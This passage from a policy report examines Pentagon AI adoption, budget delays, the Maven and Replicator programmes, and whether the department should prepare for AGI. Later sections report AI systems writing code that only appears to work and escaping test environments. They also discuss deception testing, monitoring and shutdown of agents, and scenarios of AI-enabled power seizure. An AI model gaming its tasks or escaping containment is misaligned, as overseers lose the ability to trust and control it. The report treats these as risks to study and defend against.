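Belief in AGI may have drawn money towards the military use of AI, and it has certainly done so indirectly. Investors who hoped for AGI paid for much of the research behind the frontier models that the Pentagon now uses, so the department did not have to finance the development of Gemini or Grok.

Legislators also presented preparation and adoption as parts of the same effort. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the requirement for a policy on AGI under the heading "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption", next to a provision for safe computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. The heading could be just a convenient one, but two of the steering committee's six duties explicitly include adoption, and its resource estimates could later help officials ask for more computing power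 and staff. Banks also wanted the committee's findings to inform investments and "warfighting tactics".

A simpler explanation for the largest budget increases is that officials saw what drones did in recent wars. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who works on the Pentagon's force structure and resources, pointed to drones fighting other drones in Ukraine when he defended the drone request to DefenseScoop (2026). The January memo attributes its urgency to the speed of commercial AI and the need to stay ahead of adversaries, and neither reason depends on expecting AGI.

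So there is a good case that belief in AGI has helped the military field AI through private money, but only a weak case that it has done so through the Pentagon's own budget. The second case would be much stronger if officials had justified buying tools for today's troops, in budget documents, by citing the AI they expected in a few years. The June memorandum comes closest, because there is little point in rushing to adopt new models unless one expects them to be much better than the old ones.

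### Leaders' time and classified work

The biggest gap in the evidence is how much time leaders spend on AGI. Outsiders can count the meetings that a law requires, but they can't see how long Feinberg spends reading about AGI or whether a discussion of it pushes a stalled contract off the agenda. Officials themselves might struggle to say how much of their time goes to AGI, because a single meeting about a new model may cover its use in Maven, the risk that China will steal it and what its successor will be able to do.

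Staff time is also hard to attribute to AGI preparation, and research budgets are not much clearer. The House bill includes $5.1 billion for DARPA, and some of DARPA's AI work could be useful for both AGI and ordinary military systems. A total for AGI preparation would depend on how the cost of such projects was divided between the two.

Classified work could change this answer the most. If AGI preparation counts as meaningful when it uses 5 percent of the Pentagon's AI spending, the threshold would be about $420 million a year on Scharre's estimate. Nothing in the public record suggests a programme of that size, but the intelligence agencies would do much of the monitoring for a Chinese AGI, and they publish few details of their budgets. A secret project could also take highly skilled people away from fielding existing AI, even if it cost much less.

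The steering committee's report may provide the first official figures. The law requires the committee's strategy to cover the funding, personnel and infrastructure AI will need, although the Pentagon may put the most useful numbers in a classified annex. Those figures would be estimates of future needs, and the law does not require the committee to report the time its members have already spent.

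## What has slowed the fielding of military AI?

Little public money has gone into AGI preparation, yet the US military has taken years to field AI that works. Auditors and officials have documented many of the reasons. Even the Maven Smart System, which succeeded, took nine years to get from a prototype to a secure place in the budget.

### Maven's path from prototype to programme

When the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, it funded the work without well-defined requirements to get the technology as quickly as possible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how federal agencies buy AI, reports that this left the early contracts so vague that officials later could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the project depended on. Officials have since added performance requirements to the follow-on contracts.

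Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing Maven among its intelligence office, the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. The handover stalled, and an official blamed Congress (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The NGA's part became a program of record in 2023.

The Maven Smart System, the software that commanders use, took longer. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for it worth up to $480 million, which covered five commands at first. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Deputy Secretary Feinberg did not order officials to make the system a program of record until March 2026, and they had almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System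 transition* (2026).

Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, thinks Maven's users had no formal training and too little computing power because the system lacked formal status. The services do not start organising training and maintenance until a system becomes a program of record, she told DefenseScoop for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). But she also doubts that Maven would have grown so fast if it had become one earlier, because it benefited from having very little structure. If she is right, the gap in training came partly from the same loose structure that let the software change quickly.

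*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps moved to give more of its people accounts after a broader licence took effect on 1 October.

### Money that arrives late

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the Pentagon normally needs two years to plan a purchase, put it in a budget and get the money from Congress. Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter.

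Congress also often fails to pass the defence budget before the fiscal year starts. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level. The Pentagon has begun 37 of the last 49 fiscal years under one, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). A continuing resolution generally prevents the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025). Officials can ask Congress for exceptions. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's stopgap lasted all year for the first time.

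Suppose an army unit finishes a successful trial of a supply-planning tool in October 2024. Under the normal budget cycle, the money to buy it would arrive in October 2026. But fiscal 2027 began with another stopgap budget, which runs until 11 December and bars new programs, according to NGAUS's *Fiscal 2027 Stopgap Budget is Both Good, Bad News*. The unit therefore waits at least 26 months for the tool, and by then the tool's AI model is badly out of date.

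Of the 74 acquisition programmes that GAO surveyed, 36 reported that continuing resolutions had affected their schedules. Most of these programmes buy aircraft, ammunition and other equipment, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect on AI programmes. Software firms can be more vulnerable than fighter jet makers, though, because a small company may not survive a year without a contract.

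The same problem creates the gap between funding for a prototype and funding for regular use, known in defence as the "valley of death". Research funds pay for the trial, but somebody else then has to find money for procurement and maintenance. When Hicks's staff mapped the process in 2021, they found several such gaps, including one between a prototype and a program of record and another between an established programme and production on a useful scale. In one scheme for testing promising technology in the field, nine of the first 23 projects were mature enough to pass to the services, though some of the other 14 may have deserved to fail.

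The Senate Appropriations Committee also complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" in the explanatory statement for its fiscal 2027 bill. It adds that the military has been slow to bring the lessons of current wars into training and doctrine. The committee blames years of inadequate defence budgets and the Pentagon's reliance on one-time money, which a continuing resolution does not extend. But Congress writes the continuing resolutions, so the committee is partly responsible for the problem.

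### Security approval, data and testing

A funded tool still needs an "authority to operate", in which an official accepts the security risk of running it on a particular network. Hicks's staff counted restrictions on these approvals among more than 40 barriers to innovation. For the Maven Smart System, Feinberg moved the approval power from the NGA to the research office, which also oversees the CDAO team that runs Maven. This should make approvals faster but less independent. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the transition was rushed and had probably left security flaws.

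Linking old databases also slows fielding. In 2021, Hicks ordered the Pentagon's offices to make their data visible and usable to one another, and Advana, the department's main data platform, now draws on 437 systems. Each connection needs protection, which takes time, and staff who hurry can do the work badly. MeriTalk reports that the inspector general found the CDAO had failed to put several required controls in place.

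The Pentagon often does not own the data it needs, either. NGA officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers to decide what rights to demand from Maven's vendors. GAO found that the officials wanted more training on the subject afterwards.

AI is difficult to test because no standard tests suit every system and a model's performance can deteriorate as conditions change. Officials on Project Linchpin, which builds the Army's AI infrastructure, told the auditors that the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not fit AI. Price can also stop a purchase. One vendor wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicle. The fees would have exceeded $500 million a year, and the Army refused.

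### Too few experts

All five agencies in GAO's audit had trouble getting data scientists and software engineers to help write requirements and judge bids. AGI preparation could plausibly compete with fielding for these specialists. But a Pentagon scheme that paid employees to resign is a much simpler explanation for the recent staff losses. In the first half of 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, for the scheme. A year later, 40 of the 48 weapons programmes that GAO assessed reported staffing problems, according to MeriTalk, and some attributed the problems to the scheme.

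GAO sorted the obstacles to buying AI into six groups: a shortage of experts, data rights, slow contracting, vague requirements, testing and cost. AGI preparation is not among them. On its own, this is weak evidence that AGI preparation causes no delay, because the auditors were asking about procurement, and a contracting officer might not know whether AGI preparation was taking up the deputy secretary's time.

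Two details of the audit suggest that preparing for AGI did not cause the problems it found. Four of the five agencies were civilian, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, and they had the same six problems as the Pentagon despite having far less reason to plan for AGI. By February 2025, months before Rounds introduced the bill for an AGI committee, the agencies had already awarded all 44 contracts and agreements that the auditors examined.

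### The demotion of the CDAO

When Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research office in August 2025, the strongest criticism came from people who had worked on military AI, including Radha Plumb, who had run the CDAO, and Horowitz, who had been a Pentagon official at the same time. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), they argue that the Pentagon had made the CDAO an equal of the research office so that prototypes would stop stalling. In their view, putting it inside a research organisation would signal to the services that AI was still an experiment, and would subject the CDAO's projects to the ordinary administrative and budget process.

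They cite CJADC2, the project to link the services' sensors and weapons, as an example of what a senior office can do. They say it reached a minimum working version in 18 months and spread around the world six months later. Plumb was partly defending her own record, and the project looks less successful given the GAO's finding that it had no framework for tracking progress. The CDAO had other problems before the move. In November 2024 the inspector general found delays in its planning, according to Smith (2024), in *CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG*.

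Officials promised that the move would add no new layers of review. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network that putting the innovation offices under one chief technology officer had let his office move "much more quickly". Maven's users increased about fivefold between May 2025 and September 2026, so the critics' prediction of a general slowdown looks wrong so far. But the war in Iran and the push from Hegseth and Feinberg would have raised the numbers under almost any organisational structure. A better test would be whether less prominent tools, which did not get a boost from the war, now reach units sooner or later than before.

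Plumb and Horowitz published their article five weeks before *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They blame slow fielding on bureaucracy and a false choice between fast adoption and responsible use, and they don't mention AGI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, and its contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, and negotiations failed in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, and Anthropic sued, as The Cipher Brief recounts.

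The Pentagon had to replace a model that its staff were already using in a war. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for classified work, including large suppliers such as Amazon and Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth why he had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public, and requested the full contracts (Warren, 2026). In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026).

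So the Pentagon spent roughly seven months replacing something that worked. No public evidence shows that units went without a model during that time, and the department now depends less on any one supplier. The main loss was probably the time engineers spent moving and retesting software when they could have been fielding something new.

In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026), a retired Army major general, argues that the dispute shows the danger of renting models from companies that can restrict their use. He wants the government to invest in open models that it can control. One could also draw the opposite lesson, because the Pentagon had accepted the limits when it signed and could have kept its supply by continuing to accept them.

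Either way, the two sides were arguing about contract terms, and preparation for AGI inside the Pentagon had no part in the dispute. Anthropic's worries about very advanced AI may make it more likely to insist on limits, but these limits applied to uses of a model that already existed.

### Why Replicator fell short

Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 as a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The program would cost about $1 billion over two years.

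By Replicator's deadline in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of systems. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator until that summer, said thousands more were under contract and still in production (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025). The Pentagon has never published a final count. In December 2025, after DAWG had taken over the programme, the commander of US forces in the Pacific said Replicator was "very much alive".

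Hicks and Sherman attribute much of the difficulty to funding. They had designed Replicator to work within the ordinary budget process, but Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late and never passed one for fiscal 2025. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other accounts to start the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). American industry was also unprepared, because the Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones and many of their parts.

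Press reports put more emphasis on technical problems. Responsible Statecraft cites Wall Street Journal reporting of glitches and trouble integrating the systems. Hicks and Sherman, who had left office by the deadline, write that they cannot say why the programme missed it, if it did. Their account naturally favours explanations outside their control. Thousands of drones were on contract in mid-2025, which suggests that by then the programme was short of finished drones more than money.

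The target may have been too ambitious. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, was more optimistic, and Hicks and Sherman describe his advice on whether the technology would be ready in time as especially influential. Horowitz, the leading critic of AGI preparation, therefore saw a fielding programme run late from inside the Pentagon, and Hicks and Sherman, his former colleagues, do not mention AGI in their explanation of the delay.

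Replicator gives some reason to worry that preparing for AGI could divert leaders' attention. Hicks read weekly updates, and every three months she and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chaired a meeting to clear obstacles. Hicks and Sherman say an earlier effort with the same kind of backing sped up selected programmes by an average of two to four years. The current holders of the two leaders' posts also co-chair the AI Futures Steering Committee. If its quarterly meetings replaced meetings like those Hicks held for Replicator, fielding could be delayed by much more than the hours the meetings take. But Congress created the committee four months after Replicator's deadline, so the committee cannot explain what happened to Replicator.

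### Do frontier models distract from the groundwork?

Horowitz and Kahn could accept all of this and still reply that talk of AGI does harm indirectly, by encouraging leaders to measure success by access to the newest model. Cleaning data, upgrading networks and training sergeants would then look dull, and ambitious officials would avoid them. Auditors would see only the neglected databases, so they would not list AGI as a cause of delay.

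Some evidence suggests that obstacles other than the technology itself have slowed fielding. When the Pentagon announced its eight agreements in May 2026, the only evidence of success it offered was how much staff used AI, including the hundreds of thousands of agents they had deployed. Warren, who pointed this out, is a critic of the department, but the figures are the Pentagon's own. Officials on Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure needed to support it for years afterwards. Maven's users had a powerful tool before they had formal training in it. Aaron Estes, a former defence official who now works for a cybersecurity company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust, and "not a lack of AI technology".

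However, much of the neglect predates the enthusiasm for frontier models. Hicks issued her orders on data in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because the department's records were already in a poor state. Replicator and most of GAO's examples used AI that had little to do with chatbots, and they ran into the usual problems with budgets and contracts. An official can also be impressed by a frontier model without believing in AGI. Millions of civilians were impressed by ChatGPT because it was useful to them, and a general may want a similar tool on every desk for the same reason.

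The reply would be much more convincing if budget records showed the Pentagon cutting money for data, networks or training in order to buy frontier models. Outsiders may now find that harder to check. Vincent reports that since the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, experts have been urging it to publish as much about its work as it used to.

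## Why might fielding programmes fail to prepare a military for a capability jump?

Several defence researchers think the United States could be unprepared for AI that suddenly became much stronger, even if Congress passed every defence budget on time and the Pentagon fixed its contracts and databases and gave every unit useful AI. A military learns how to use a particular tool by fielding it, but this gives the government little idea what to do when a company, a rival or a criminal gets a tool that nobody has used before.

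### Who makes this argument

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND made the argument in a February 2025 paper on five hard national security problems that AGI could cause. Mitre summarised it for a Senate subcommittee a month later in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, introduced his bill for an AGI steering committee that July.

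In Mitre's summary, AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopted it widely. It might help people with no expertise make dangerous weapons, or act on its own in ways its makers never intended. The race to build it could also start a war, because governments might act on what they feared a rival had.

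Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. An office that provides staff with chatbots has no reason to plan for that. Mitre also warned in a later talk that easing one of the security problems AGI poses could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, keeping a powerful model secret might stop criminals from getting it but make Beijing more suspicious.

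Mitre agrees with Horowitz about adoption and cites his 2010 book, but applies the idea to gradual shifts in power. The other problems Mitre describes could arise before any army had adopted anything.

RAND's AGI researchers, like the companies that sell existing AI, have backers with their own views on AI. The researchers' donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

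Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon during Trump's first term, thinks faster fielding helps the United States compete with China but does nothing about a system that escapes human control. He distinguishes the race with China for economic and military power from the race towards superintelligence, which he describes as "humanity against time". He wants the United States to win the race with China and AI to reach troops in months instead of years, but he doubts that anyone can win the race towards superintelligence and thinks countries can only survive it.

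Beall wants funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project for alignment research, and plans for nationalising AI development if it threatened the constitutional order. His whole programme would therefore cost far more than the small sums the Pentagon has visibly spent on AGI preparation.

Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, has a more practical idea of what it means to be "AGI ready". In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he expects AGI to cut the time between military innovations from decades to weeks. Laboratories, test ranges and factories would then be scarcer than good ideas. He also wants satellite links that could send all the data from a two-week submarine mission to an American data centre in seconds. These preparations overlap with fielding much more than Mitre's concerns do, but an office that buys drones for today's units has little reason to pay for spare factory space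 or a wind tunnel that nobody needs yet.

### Noticing that a jump is under way

Beall wants early warning of capability jumps and foreign AGI programmes, and classified tests of American models. This would require analysts who follow AI companies at home and abroad, access to models before their release, and deciding in advance which results should trigger a warning.

Even people inside a company can struggle to tell whether AI is speeding up its research. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and saw performance data on unreleased models. But Anthropic could redact the results, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses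 that most of the evidence the team had found most informative was removed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. If a company and its invited reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a Pentagon analyst with only public information has little chance of settling the question.

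Relying on a single measurement is also risky. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, so an agency that watched only pretraining loss would have missed it.

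GenAI.mil is no substitute for this kind of monitoring. Its 1.5 million users see a model only after its developer has released it, and they don't see what Chinese companies are developing. Even if they all used chatbots every day, they might not learn of a jump until they were given the new model.

### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. A rival that stole the weights could therefore make the same jump almost immediately. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing weights. He cites RAND experts who found that reliable defences were years away.

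To prevent theft, Beall wants AI companies to follow security rules like those for defence contractors, and cloud companies to check who is renting their computers. He also wants contingency plans for commando raids and for the assassination of leading researchers.

The Pentagon's security approvals cover its own networks, not the AI company's data centre, where the next model may be in training. Wide fielding can even increase the security risk if it puts copies of the model's weights in more places.

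### Defending against someone else's AI

Beall warns that engineers designed power grids and financial networks to withstand attacks at human speed. Preparing them for faster attacks could mean using the strongest available model to find flaws before an enemy does, disconnecting the most important systems from the internet, and practising how to run a power station by hand. Defence against the amateur weapon-makers Mitre describes would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stocking treatments.

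RAND ran an exercise to test what officials would want in a "robot insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants set three priorities: fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written beforehand. An exercise can't show that these measures would work, but it suggests what people find they lack when they have to improvise.

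*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI, whatever course AGI takes. Because the strategy does not aim to win the AGI race or slow it down, it would avoid the huge costs of the Manhattan Project-style AGI programme proposed by the U.S.-China commission.

A drone that can hit a truck despite jamming can't help a hospital whose computers hackers have locked. Much of the infrastructure at risk is civilian, so a country could be easy to attack even if its military used AI superbly.

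### Deciding who may use a very strong system

The Pentagon often measures fielding by the number of users, which makes sense for a tool that drafts orders but much less sense for a model that could break into most of the world's networks. The government would need to decide in advance who could authorise such a model's use, who would check the records, and which uses would require a second official or notice to Congress.

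James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, cites research on another danger, that heads of state, generals or company leaders might seize power using AI workers loyal only to them. Human soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but this protection would weaken if a leader no longer needed them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over acceptable uses of Claude suggests that people settle such questions slowly. If officials had Mitre's million programmers, they might need to reach an agreement in days, and giving more people accounts would not settle its terms.

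### Handling a system that acts against instructions

Brundage reports that AI systems sometimes write code that they expect people to accept even though it doesn't solve the problem. In 2026, AI models also escaped test environments designed to contain them, so disobedience is no longer purely hypothetical. Preparation includes testing for deception, monitoring agents with separate software, limiting what they can access, and practising how to isolate them. Beall also wants shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override.

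Ordinary users would soon complain about an agent that deleted their files, but they are much less likely to notice one whose work looks convincing and is subtly wrong. Militaries learn even less about this problem from fielding drones, because the guidance module on a Ukrainian FPV drone follows a truck for a few hundred metres and cannot resist its operator.

### Talking to rivals in a crisis

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, while governments are unsure what their rivals have. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but AI progress happens in code and private data centres. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

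Karl Mueller of RAND adds that a false belief can be as dangerous as a real weapon. If China wrongly believed that an American company was about to produce a disarming cyber weapon, it might attack the company's data centre. His remedies include making such an attack likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance through transparency.

Governments need to prepare well in advance to reassure a rival. Officials need a channel to their counterparts, a shared vocabulary, and a decision about what they could reveal without helping the rival. Brundage suggests that countries could account for how they use most of their large computing clusters, which would leave less room for secret projects. He also notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. Buying more drones would not reassure Beijing about an American data centre, and might make it more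 suspicious.

### How likely is a jump?

A capability jump would be too fast for the Pentagon's two-year budget cycle if it changed what AI can do within about two years, even if it didn't produce superintelligence.

AI has already made a capability jump in mathematics. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024) argued against expecting AGI by 2027, partly because GPT-4's accuracy never rose above 10 percent on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. By November 2026, 27 months later, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids flow, as the pseudonymous forum writer gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The weaknesses Kannegieter described were real, but they lasted little longer than one budget cycle.

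Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can learn quickly by trial and error when a computer can check its answers. Hacking is similar, since an attack on a test network either works or fails, but no computer can check a plan to cross a defended river. The advances in mathematics are therefore better evidence that AI could suddenly improve at hacking than that it could become brilliant at military command.

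By mid-May 2026, for example, the advanced cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become a concern for the Treasury, the State and Commerce Departments, the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Basic questions were still open, such as what companies should report before releasing a model, how quickly they should disclose a theft of model weights, and what would happen if a company stopped sharing information voluntarily. GenAI.mil was already in wide use by then, but officials could not answer these questions from its users' experience with chatbots.

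Washington responded with the June order on frontier models and the September safety accord, but both came after Mythos existed and relied on voluntary cooperation. Mythos was not an isolated case. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own framework.

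The evidence for a much larger jump is harder to interpret. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would use them for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

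The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. If this is the natural logarithm, perplexity used to fall by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent a year.

The change could have less dramatic explanations. The forum writer gw thinks OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the same break. The loss data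 are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but weak evidence of a runaway process.

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

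Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Growth in computing power did not cause it, so Anthropic must have been improving its algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast on the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

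If this acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year, according to what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation. In the defence press, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace. He considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself faster until it reaches superintelligence, "far from inevitable".

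The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that has run since 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, because of the same training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly supports this, finding strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributing it to reasoning models. But even a single doubling would matter to the Pentagon, because a purchase that takes two years would then span four years of progress at the old rate.

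Forecasts from 2025 disagree even more. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that computers don't care about anything, so they cannot supply the judgement that guides decisions in war. His argument may justify keeping people in command, but it is a poor reason to expect no dangerous jumps, because a program can break into a network without caring about anything.

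Planning for sudden improvements in particular fields is much easier to justify than planning for superintelligence within a year. The government has already had to deal with one such improvement, from Mythos, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of superintelligence that soon.

### What could a jump achieve in war?

Lindsay's essay was one of several sceptical pieces from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned the Kreps collection with RAND. In another, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger accepts that AGI would help a military but thinks people exaggerate how much it could win.

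One of Weisiger's reasons is that opponents can make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two valleys, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. Even a perfectly intelligent defender will guard the wrong valley half the time. AGI might have devised the German plan for invading France in 1940, but the plan would still have been a gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the attackers if they had understood it sooner.

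The advantage from speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jammers and nets. Weisiger expects an enemy to concentrate on destroying any system that gives an army a large advantage, so the army would have to keep replacing it, and its factories' output would limit what AGI could do. He also thinks many of the benefits of speed will come from AI well short of AGI. This supports Horowitz's view that breakthroughs reach the battlefield only when militaries adopt them.

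Nuclear weapons also limit what a capability jump could achieve. Fearon argues that a disarming first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right and could not be tested realistically. Even a country facing perfect missile defences could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's city. He therefore thinks wonder weapons and shifts in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack.

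These are strong arguments against expecting AGI to win a major war quickly, but much weaker arguments against preparation, because a technology can badly harm a country without winning anyone a war. A criminal group can use a stolen hacking model without changing its doctrine or waiting for equipment to be manufactured. Weisiger considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AGI to significantly outperform people, though he thinks disconnected systems would limit the damage. Fearon expects the worst effects to come from terrorists and other small groups with biological or chemical weapons, and wants more policy effort on that problem and, to some extent, on instability between states.

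### Which preparations survive?

Defensive work stays the most useful after a capability jump, partly because the sceptics' own arguments rely on it. Disconnecting networks limits an AI cyberattack only if it is done beforehand, and a nuclear force can survive a first strike only if its owner has kept it hidden or dispersed. Lavelle's factories and test ranges also stay useful, since Weisiger expects resupply to limit what AGI can do in war.

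Monitoring and weight protection are still useful, but for a narrower purpose. If a rival's army needs years to adopt a stolen model, theft is less likely to decide a war. But hackers could use the model at once, so early warning would be most valuable for cyber defence. Crisis communication also remains useful. Weisiger thinks AGI will destabilise politics only if leaders overestimate what it can do soon. Direct talks are one of the few ways to correct a rival's overestimate.

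Rules on access require few resources, and the Pentagon already needs some of them for the agents it uses. There is no good case for racing to build AGI for a decisive military advantage, or for planning to bomb a rival's data centres before it gains one.

The replies about war barely address the problem of control. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and the example of a coin toss between two valleys doesn't show whether a company can shut down its model. Monitoring and shutdown drills are worth having for today's agents. The case for Beall's most expensive request, alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, depends on how likely a loss of control is and on whether the money would reduce that risk.

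## Does fielding today's AI make a military readier for stronger AI?

Monitoring and shutdown drills that prepare a military for AGI also help it with today's AI. Similarly, some of what it builds to field today's AI is what it would need if a much stronger model appeared, but other ways of fielding AI would leave it worse off in that case.

### What serves both purposes

Computing power on classified networks is the clearest example. A model that reads secret intelligence must run on computers approved for classified information. Kane and Chaudhry report that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex. So the Pentagon could sign a contract for a new model in a day and still lack enough approved computers to run it.

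Fast security approval also helps a military both field today's AI and prepare for stronger AI. A single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers nobody reported getting one in under six. Suppliers now release new models every few months. If a supplier releases one every three months and approval takes a year, the approved version is four generations old by the time soldiers can use it. Defense One reported that Cameron Stanley said choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months, but that the whole process, from the first public announcement to authority to operate, "could be 18 months".

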